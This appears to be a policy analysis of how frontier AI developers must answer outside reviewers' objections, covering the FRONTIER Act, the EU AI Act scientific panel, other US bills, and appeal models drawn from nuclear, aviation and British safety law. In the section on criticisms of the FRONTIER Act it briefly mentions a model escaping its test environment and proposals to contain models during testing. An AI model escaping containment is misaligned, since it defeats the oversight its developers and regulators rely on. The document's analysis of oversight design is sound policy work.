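The closest the United States has come to such a board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration modeled on the NTSB and set up in 2022. In April 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into senior officials' email accounts, and recommended changes. No law required Microsoft to answer, but that June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. A company may well reply voluntarily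 soon after a public failure if the government is one of its largest customers.

Witnesses at a Senate hearing that January had objected that some of the cyber board's members worked for companies with a stake in the results, and that the board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. Another weakness was that it existed by executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

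Timing is a bigger difficulty. The NTSB and the CSB mostly work after accidents, and their findings can still be useful a year or more later because the same type of aircraft or plant will still be operating. A developer decides only once whether to release a model, often within weeks of testing it. If a reviewer objected on the day of release and the developer had 90 days to answer, any early harm would happen before the reply.

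The DNFSB is a closer model because it looks for problems before an accident. It keeps staff at major weapons sites and examines designs for new facilities before the department builds them, so it raises many of its objections while there is still time to act on them. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI could do something similar. But a weapons plant takes years to build, and even the DNFSB's basic sequence of draft, answer and plan takes longer than the preparation for many model releases.

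The long deadlines suit objections that apply to a series of models. DeepMind's reviewers complained that nine of 11 tests of situational awareness were versions of one task, and METR objected to how Anthropic's survey treated a missing answer. Either company could publicly accept or refuse the objection within 90 days and, if it accepted, use better tests for its next safety case. Neither Anthropic's rules on outside review nor the dispute process in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce requires such a reply, but a company could promise one now without delaying any release.

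The developer would have to answer an objection to a particular release within days, and before the release. The rule for imminent threats at weapons sites suggests that the most serious objections should go to someone senior to the person who wants to go ahead. At OpenAI that would be the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the committee had to publish its answer and reasons, a reviewer would get a decision from directors who are supposed to consider only the company's mission when they rule on safety. The reviewer would still need a temporary hold on the release, because a published refusal can shame a company after a bad release but can't undo the release.

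## Review bodies and expert panels in frontier AI laws and bills

The American boards for transport, chemical and nuclear weapons safety can make a government department answer their objections. No federal law yet requires such answers for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would come closest by making the largest developers hire licensed outside reviewers and answer them on a fixed schedule. The European Union already has a panel of scientists that can alert regulators to a dangerous model. Under either system an objection can start an official process, but nobody in government has to rule on it by a set date.

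### The reviewers the FRONTIER Act would create

The bill before the House of Representatives, H.R. 9925, would have independent verification organizations (IVOs) do the reviews. IVOs are private bodies licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are companies that, with their affiliates, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years.

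The IVO assesses whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This includes models the company uses only in-house. The company must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO's report must describe anything that limited what it could examine.

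The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months, and the bill doesn't tie its assessments to model releases. A developer must publish its own report on a new model by the day it deploys the model but doesn't need the IVO's opinion first, so the model could be in use for months before the IVO formally objects to it. The Under Secretary could shorten this wait by ordering an extra assessment, which the bill allows at any time, including after a big change to a model.

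The first reports would also be some way off, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first license to hire an IVO.

### One objection, from report to opinion

Suppose the law is in force, and on March 1, 2028, an IVO delivers a report on a developer whose new model is already on sale. The developer claims that the model gives amateurs no material help in making a biological weapon. The IVO objects that the trial behind this claim had only eight participants, who each had one afternoon. It recommends a larger and longer trial, and tighter filters on biology questions until the results are in.

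| Latest date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| March 15 | 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommendations |
| March 22 | 21 | The IVO sends the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| March 31 | 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's opinion |

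Suppose the developer agrees to run the larger trial but not to tighten the filters, and the IVO considers this inadequate. By March 31 the Under Secretary knows that the two sides disagree, but the bill doesn't require anyone to decide who is right, and the model stays on sale. The bill penalizes developers for failing to answer, denying access or misrepresenting the facts, but not for turning down a recommendation.

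The text requires the developer to describe the actions it will take, but not to give reasons, and it has no step for a developer that disagrees. The Secretary of Energy must publish the reasoning behind a final refusal of a recommendation from the weapons sites' safety board. A developer would probably explain itself anyway, since silence would look bad, but a duty to answer each recommendation with reasons would add almost no burden.

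The IVO sends its opinion on the developer's answer to the developer, which passes it to the government up to nine days later with its own summary of the findings. The developer can't hide the original objection, because the Under Secretary already has the full report. If new information shows that the developer's account is misleading, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. In the faster exchange that follows, the developer answers within seven days, the IVO gives its opinion within seven more, and both reach the Under Secretary by day 21.

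The government would have some ways to press the developer. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the IVO's findings. The Attorney General could sue if the developer had broken its own published framework, so an objection that a promised safeguard is missing would have more legal force than an objection that the framework promises too little. The licensing rules must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it most naturally describes what an IVO must do to keep its license. If it also applies to developers, the Under Secretary could write a rule that makes some recommendations binding, though developers would almost certainly contest that reading.

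### When the IVO thinks a catastrophe is near

The IVO has a quicker route for a model that it determines poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For example, if the IVO's own tests convinced it on April 3 that the model gives amateurs substantial help and that the danger is immediate, it would have to refer the matter by April 6.

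1. By April 6 the IVO refers the matter to the Secretary.
2. The Secretary decides whether to act, with no deadline. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on April 10, which takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer. The order can suspend the model altogether or restrict only part of its use, such as answers to biology questions.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on May 25, or earlier if a hearing requested by the developer ends quickly.
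4. Before then the Secretary can issue a final order, which needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary signs it on May 22, it runs for 90 days, until August 20.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a fresh finding each time. One renewal would take it to November 18.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years. A provisional order is a temporary hold of the kind used in other industries, and the government bears the burden of renewing it.

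The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, the department's AI security official, but makes the decision alone. The Secretary could therefore restrict a model that the Under Secretary considers safe, or leave unrestricted a model that both the Under Secretary and the IVO consider dangerous. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to reply to the IVO. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. At the nuclear weapons sites, by contrast, the president rules on the most urgent warnings.

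The 45-day limit could also end a justified hold by accident. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force. A developer may take 10 days to ask for a hearing and the department 30 days to rule on it, which leaves five days for the final order. If the department ruled late, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. Briefly extending the provisional order whenever the department misses its deadline would fix this.

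The definition of the trigger is loose. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending". A risk may be present even if the harm is years away, so a Secretary who wanted to act could argue that any model with a dangerous ability poses an imminent risk. A developer would reply that Congress wouldn't have added "imminent" if it had meant any catastrophic risk.

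The cost of stopping a model gives the Secretary a reason to read the definition narrowly. In the earlier hypothetical, each day of delay cost $10 million and waiting averted half the harm, so a 45-day order would cost $450 million. If the harm would be $1 billion, the order is worthwhile only when the danger is at least 90 percent likely to be real. If the harm would be $50 billion, the threshold is 1.8 percent. Many risks that just meet the bill's definition therefore wouldn't justify stopping a widely used model, but a small chance of a much larger disaster would.

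### What the expert panels do, and how an IVO keeps its license

The FRONTIER Act provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, but they would advise the Under Secretary only on granting and revoking IVO licenses. They would not help decide whether an IVO or a developer is right about a model. This is a missed opportunity, because a panel of biologists would be better able than a Commerce Secretary to judge whether eight people and one afternoon were enough. The Under Secretary might raise the question indirectly by asking a panel whether an IVO that had approved a dangerous model should lose its license, but by then the model would have been in use for some time.

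An IVO must lose its license if models it has verified turn out not to reduce catastrophic risk enough, unless it can show that it reported the problem, that it recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make those fixes was to blame. In the example, an IVO that had asked for tighter filters could keep its license after a disaster that those filters would have prevented.

The exception gives reviewers an incentive to put objections in writing, which is useful because a reviewer who depends on a client's fees has reasons to keep quiet. But an IVO could also protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a fix for each, which would make a serious objection hard to find. The requirement that the fixes would have been adequate limits this only a little, because a long list is more likely to include an adequate one. The Under Secretary could ask IVOs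 to rank their objections by severity and consider the ranking when deciding whether the exception applies.

The developer chooses and pays its IVO, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result in the separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Licensed IVOs would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Few organizations might take on the work without that immunity, but it removes one penalty for a careless review.

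### Arguments over the FRONTIER Act

The bill came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, says it will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, welcomed it as the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification of frontier AI. Fathom also called it a starting point, which is fair because the bill creates reviewers when no one has settled how much their opinions should count.

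There are good reasons not to let an IVO block a model by itself. IVOs don't exist yet, and nobody knows how good their judgment will be. A private firm with a veto over a product worth billions could abuse or sell that veto. American courts are also wary of giving private parties governmental power. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* partly because a public agency, rather than the private company that helps run the program, had the final say. A law that let an IVO's opinion stop a release automatically would invite a similar challenge.

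None of this explains why the bill requires no official to settle an objection. The bill has one procedure for emergencies and another for exchanging letters, and most serious objections will fall between the two. For example, METR's objection to Anthropic's evidence on automated research involved no emergency, so under this bill it would have led to an adverse opinion and no further action. Requiring the Under Secretary to rule within, say, 30 days of receiving an adverse opinion, with power to order a specific fix, would fill that gap and leave the decision with a public official. It would also give the Under Secretary a large workload and a strong temptation to side with whoever complains loudest.

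The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wants to add rules on containing models during testing. He proposed this after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The addition is sensible because an IVO report every six months is a slow way to catch a model that escapes its test environment.

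### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act lets a group of scientists raise the alarm without a developer hiring them. In 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, invited applications for a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Members have to be independent of the companies that provide AI. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

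- A general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union.
- A model qualifies as one with "systemic risk", a category with extra safety duties. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. "Reason to suspect" is a deliberately low bar because the panel may not have seen the evidence needed to prove its point. If the panel lacks information, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer, but the Commission can refuse.

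After an alert from the panel, the Commission may use its powers to investigate once it has informed the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can request documents and, if they aren't enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. It can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores these measures risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must tell the Board what measures it takes. The Act sets no deadline for responding to an alert and doesn't require the Commission to tell the panel why it hasn't acted.

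If the panel doubted the same eight-person trial, it could send an alert as soon as it suspected a concrete risk, without waiting for the next six-monthly report, and the Commission could demand the trial data. But unlike an IVO, a panel that had never been inside the company might not know how many people took part. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models reduces this problem for its signatories, who promise to give the AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models.

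| Point | FRONTIER Act, ordinary objection | FRONTIER Act, emergency | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objects | An IVO that the developer hires | The same IVO | A scientific panel that the Commission appoints |
| Who decides | Nobody has to | The Secretary of Commerce | The European Commission |
| Default meanwhile | Deployment continues | Deployment continues until the Secretary serves an order | Deployment continues until the Commission acts |
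| Threshold | The IVO finds that the safeguards don't reduce catastrophic risk enough | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, for an alert; "necessary and appropriate", for a restriction |
| Deadline to decide | None | None to answer a referral | None |

The Commission has a wider choice of measures than the Secretary of Commerce would have, and it doesn't need to find that a catastrophe is imminent. But the EU AI Act applies mainly to models put on the European market. It would usually not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research, while the FRONTIER Act covers those models too.

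The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Four months later, it is too early to know how seriously the Commission will take an alert. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts, so outsiders may not hear of the first one, or of a decision to ignore it.

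### Other bills in the Senate

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the negotiators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps.

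That last power would let the Secretary shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO has to explain what is wrong with a developer's safeguards. The Secretary could instead tell the developer to show that its safeguards were reasonable, and gaps in its evidence would count against it. This is a mild version of affirmative safety, though how mild would depend on whether an unconvincing answer was enough to block a release. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government should have.

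They also disagree about who should test the models. Stan reported that Klobuchar wants any agreement to require developers to work with government experts. If government staff ran the tests, they would work for the same government as the official who makes the decision. That would make it harder for the official to ignore their findings, but also harder for them to publish an objection to the decision.

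Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has put forward another plan for catastrophic risks. On the same day, a House Democrat offered a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits give a reviewer's objection a different kind of force, because a developer that rejected a written warning would have to explain why in court after an accident.

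Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI Safety Board could give the Commerce Department better advice. But if the Secretary made the final decision, as under the FRONTIER Act, the board's objections would not have much influence unless a reply to them were required.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, takes the strictest approach to the default rule. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The program would test models and report on them, and the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. However, a developer that cooperated fully could apparently still deploy a model that got a bad result.

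### Anthropic's proposal

After publishing a policy framework in June 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

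They have a point about who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act first, and the developer has to obey the order while contesting it. Anthropic's version would require the government to win in court before it could stop anything, so the model would stay in use during the case. This resembles merger law, except that merging companies have to wait while the agency gathers its evidence, and a developer wouldn't. Anthropic's version does protect developers from a Secretary who uses safety as a pretext. Anthropic has reason to take that risk seriously, given its long dispute with the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk. Letting a judge order a short hold on limited evidence would address much of that worry without leaving a dangerous model in use throughout a trial.

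Dropping the licenses would let more evaluators start work sooner. But it would also remove the FRONTIER Act's main way of punishing a reviewer who approves unsafe models, and make it easier for a developer to choose a lenient one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. No outside body rules on whether the framework is good enough. The law gives more help to objectors inside the company. Large developers must offer staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a danger, and must update the person who reported it every month on the investigation. These updates don't settle the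 objection, but the FRONTIER Act would guarantee an IVO less than this.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The version legislators first passed would have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, which was the only provision that could have allowed a successful objection to block deployment.

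Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the June draft appeared.

The FRONTIER Act would override much of this. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting, and Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) interpreted the June draft the same way. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, whereas the July bill sets no end date. Developers would benefit from facing one set of reviewers instead of several, but if Congress got the procedure wrong, no state could try a better one. California's reporting channel for staff might survive, since whistleblowing isn't on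 the bill's list of subjects. State attorneys general could still choose to receive IVO reports and sue developers for penalties.

### Where each stands in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December. The Senate talks first broke down over how far the bill should go. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described this as a bad sign for the bill most likely to produce action that year. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee session on the bill would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

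The House was no faster. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. At about the same time, Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said that a committee vote on the bipartisan plan for AI guardrails might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

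| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on July 23 and sent to two House committees; LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In negotiation, with talks stalled since September |
| Cantwell's framework | A proposal |
| Warner's AI Safety Board | A proposal |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
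| Anthropic's bill | A draft; Anthropic said in October that it would rewrite the wording on state laws |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |

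## Appealing to a hearing officer or a tribunal

Whoever rules on an objection can get it wrong. In a merits appeal, a new decision-maker reconsiders the question, including the technical facts, and can replace the original ruling. In judicial review, a court checks only whether the decision was lawful and reasoned. Most merits appeals against safety decisions are open to companies that an official has ordered to stop doing something.

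Anyone designing such an appeal has to choose who may bring it, how soon, who must prove what, who judges it, whether they can consider new evidence, and whether the disputed decision stands in the meantime. Existing and proposed systems differ on nearly all of these:

| Choice | UK safety notice | US reactor license | FRONTIER Act emergency order | EU fine under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
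| Who can start it | Whoever received the notice | People the reactor could harm | The developer | The developer |
| Time limit | 21 days | Long 60 days; a March 2026 proposal would allow 30 | 10 days | About two months |
| Who decides | An employment tribunal | Usually one lawyer and two technical judges | The Secretary of Commerce | EU judges |
| Who must prove the case | The inspector, that the risk existed | The applicant, that the reactor meets the rules | The Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | The Commission, that the developer broke the rules |
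| New evidence | Allowed | Allowed | Not specified | Allowed on the size of the fine |
| Meanwhile | Depends on the type of notice | A new reactor has waited for its license | The order stands | The fine stands, but the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee |

### Safety notices in Britain

British health and safety inspectors can serve two kinds of notice on a business. An improvement notice gives it time to correct a breach of the law. A prohibition notice stops an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious personal injury, and it can take effect immediately. Section 24 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets the recipient appeal to an employment tribunal, which can cancel, confirm or change the notice. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal directs otherwise.

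An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice but not a prohibition notice, so the business bears the burden of delay when someone could be badly hurt, and everyone else bears it when the problem is less urgent. However, a company can appeal against an improvement notice to buy time. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns in its guide *Notice of appeal* that the conditions behind a suspended notice may continue past the date for correcting them. For frontier AI, an order to run a better trial could work like an improvement notice, and an order not to publish a model's weights could work like a prohibition notice.

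The leading case on new evidence is the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). In April 2013 an inspector served a prohibition notice on Chevron after deciding that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to the helideck of a North Sea installation unsafe. Chevron appealed and had the metal tested. Every piece passed the British strength standard except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was.

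The judges rejected the regulator's argument that the tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew or should have known. They said the tribunal had to decide whether the risk had existed on the day of the notice, and could use later tests to find out. They added that this was no criticism of the inspector, who often has to act urgently on incomplete information and might act more readily knowing that an appeal can correct a mistake. The notice had protected people in the meantime, since breaching it would have been a crime even if a tribunal later canceled it.

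An official could stop a release because of a worrying test result, and the developer could respond with a better test. This is a good arrangement for AI because the first evidence of danger will often be weak.

The weakness of the British system is its lack of expertise. Employment tribunals spend most of their time on disputes between workers and employers. The law allows them to appoint assessors to help with safety appeals, but doesn't require them to. In *Mr L Griffiths and Others v Northampton Borough Council* (2020), an employment tribunal judge sitting alone dismissed a company's appeal against a prohibition notice.

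### Reactor licensing boards

The NRC's licensing boards have the expertise that employment tribunals lack. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a board has three members, one qualified to run legal proceedings and two with technical or other relevant qualifications. In practice a lawyer usually sits with engineers or scientists who played no part in the staff's review of the application.

A person who could be harmed by a reactor, such as someone living nearby, can ask for a hearing. The request must contain at least one "contention", a specific challenge to the license application backed by facts or expert opinion. The board can reject a vague contention without a hearing. The objector gets a fresh ruling on the disputed point, though this isn't strictly an appeal, since the hearing on a new reactor has normally been held before the license was issued.

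Utah used the process against Private Fuel Storage, a group of utilities that applied in 1997 to store used reactor fuel in Skull Valley. F-16 fighters flew over the valley on their way to a training range. The utilities could ignore the danger of a crash only if its probability was below one in a million per year. Their estimate assumed that a pilot would usually steer away from the site before ejecting. In 2003 the board rejected that assumption and put the probability at about four in a million.

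The utilities then argued that a crash would seldom break open a storage cask. The board accepted this argument two to one in 2005, with a technical judge dissenting, and the NRC issued the license the next year. The utilities never built the site. Utah lost the case, but it had forced the utilities to analyze a danger they had dismissed. A judge without technical training might have struggled to see how much depended on the assumption about pilots.

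A new NRC rule aims to speed up these hearings and finish most cases in about a year, according to the agency's announcement, republished as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start soon after a board admits a contention, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The law firm Orrick argued in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the old process sometimes led to long litigation over issues that mattered little for safety. The proposal would save a projected $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*.

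Starting earlier saves months, but objectors may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's safety evaluation. A separate change affects the hearing that the law requires for some licenses even when nobody objects. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), describes the new version as emphasizing early public participation. The citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert complains in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) that the hearing now takes place 30 days after the agency accepts an application for review and produces no findings. A hearing that early is a good time to raise concerns, but it can't check the staff's safety review, which hasn't been written yet.

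### The FRONTIER Act hearing

Under the House of Representatives bill, a developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional emergency order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can appoint an officer to run the hearing but still makes the ruling. Because the Secretary also issued the order, the process is closer to a request for reconsideration than to a merits appeal.

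The developer gets some protection, because the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but the NRC uses it too. A company that receives an immediately effective NRC order can ask a licensing board to lift the immediate effect if the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. There, evidence is adequate if it would convince a reasonably cautious person, which can take less than showing that a danger is more likely than not.

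A low standard suits a 45-day hold on a model that might be dangerous, but it is less suitable for a long one. The Secretary can renew a final order every 90 days without offering another hearing, so four renewals after the first final order would keep a model off the market for well over a year based on one early hearing. The developer could still go to court once the order was final, or ask the Secretary to lift it, which requires an answer within 14 days. Asking the Secretary is useful for a developer that has fixed the problem, but the request goes to the same official who issued the order.

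Aviation has a better arrangement. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's license in an emergency, the pilot must stop flying at once but can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which has 60 days to rule. The pilot also has 48 hours to argue that there is no emergency, and the board must rule on that within five days. Congress could give the FRONTIER Act's hearings to a similar body with technical members. The president might be able to dismiss those members at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but they wouldn't work for the Secretary whose order they were judging.

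Even the bill's weak hearing would improve on what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on June 12 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic cut off all users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the order "a secret letter issued without warning". The department withdrew it after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

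The dispute ended reasonably quickly through negotiation, but no independent body ruled on whether the order had been justified. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. The FRONTIER Act might not guarantee a hearing in a case like this. Its hearing procedure is compulsory only when the government acts, at least in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary could issue another export order and cite the danger of foreign access instead.

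### Fines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on developers of general-purpose models, so its judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Court's lower chamber would hear the case first. EU judges already have this power in competition cases and occasionally use it against the company. In 2007, they raised a price-fixing fine on the German chemical maker BASF by about €54,000.

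The judges can substitute their own decision for the Commission's only on the fine. If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, they can annul an unlawful order but can't replace it. A developer therefore has a fuller appeal against a €15 million fine than against the withdrawal of a model that may be worth far more. The Act gives the scientific panel no appeal if the Commission ignores its alert.

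### Reviewers and the public

Most of these systems let a company challenge a decision to block its activity but give nobody an equivalent way to challenge a decision to allow it. A British worker can't appeal an inspector's decision not to serve a notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO has no right to a hearing if the Secretary ignores its warning of an imminent danger. Nuclear licensing is the main exception.

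Who can appeal affects which mistakes get corrected. Suppose an official blocks 100 releases and permits another 100, and is wrong about ten in each group. If only developers can appeal, and appeals correct half of the wrong blocks, five wrong blocks and all ten wrong permissions remain. The official also learns only about the errors that were too strict, and may become more lenient as a result.

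The people who would suffer from a wrongly granted permission aren't at a developer's hearing. The Secretary is supposed to represent them, but can hardly do so when the complaint is that the Secretary didn't act. A reviewer who has seen the evidence is the obvious person to bring that complaint.

The main argument against giving reviewers an appeal is that they have less at stake than developers. A developer deserves a hearing because a government order takes something from it, which isn't true of a reviewer whose objection is rejected. Reviewers could also use appeals to delay a release. An IVO might appeal routinely, because not appealing could look careless after a disaster.

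The first objection is right about the reviewer but overlooks the people the reviewer is trying to protect. Whether the other objections hold depends on the rules. Ireland has long let people who commented on a planning application appeal if the local council approves it, and the builder normally can't start until the appeal ends. Neighbors in England have no such right. The Irish system has been open to abuse. The broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2023 that some objectors had sought money to drop their objections. But Ireland shows that a country can give objectors this right and still build things.

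For frontier AI, a reviewer's appeal could be limited to objections the reviewer put in writing before the decision, with a few days to file and a few weeks for a ruling. During the appeal, a model available through an interface could stay in use, but the developer could not release model weights until the appeal ended.

IVOs might not use their right to appeal, though, because they depend on developers' fees. Many US states pay a consumer advocate to challenge electricity prices on behalf of customers. A publicly funded safety advocate could likewise pursue an IVO's objection when the IVO was reluctant to appeal.

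### Experts, secrets and time

An appeal body needs people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the developer, and there are few of them. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, both work inside OpenAI. A researcher who has taken a developer's money or reviewed the disputed model would be a poor judge of the appeal. The FRONTIER Act would have the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report each year on whether there are enough IVOs, but it includes no plan for finding qualified judges.

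In 2023, Ireland's planning appeals board had too few members and a backlog of more than 3,000 cases. A permanent panel like the NRC's could recruit and train people before the first urgent case.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to show the developer everything the order relied on, and the hearing provision has no exception for classified material. A Secretary whose best evidence came from spies might have to choose between revealing it and leaving it out. British courts sometimes use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't. These lawyers normally can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards. This arrangement would work badly for a technical dispute, since the developer's engineers are often best able to spot a mistake in a test.

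Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the government's tests classified while publishing the capability levels that trigger a review. A developer would then at least know which level it was accused of crossing. In a reviewer's appeal, most of the confidential information would belong to the developer, and the judges could hear that evidence in private, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission boards do.

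The time an appeal takes may be the hardest problem. Chevron's case took nearly five years from the inspection to the Supreme Court's ruling. Courts were still ruling in late 2025 on Intel's challenge to a 2009 European Commission competition fine, long after the computer chips involved were obsolete. AI models are replaced much faster. Claude Mythos 5 was already released when the government restricted it in June 2026, and by November 9 Anthropic had Mythos 5.2. The NRC now plans six months for even its simplest hearings, so a hearing that began in June would have ended after that date.

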